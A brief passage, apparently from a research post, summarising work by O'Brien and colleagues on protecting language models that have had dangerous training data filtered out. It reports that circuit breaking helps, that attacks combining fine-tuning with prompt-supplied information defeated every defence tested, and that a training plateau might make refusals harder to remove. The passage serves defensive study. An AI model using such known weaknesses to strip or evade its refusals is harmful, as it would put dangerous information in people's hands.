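A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone includes in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity on harmful material, helped prevent this. But none of the defences they tested withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. A plateau might also complement filtering by making it harder to train away the refusals that stop a model from using such information, but O'Brien and colleagues did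 not test this combination.
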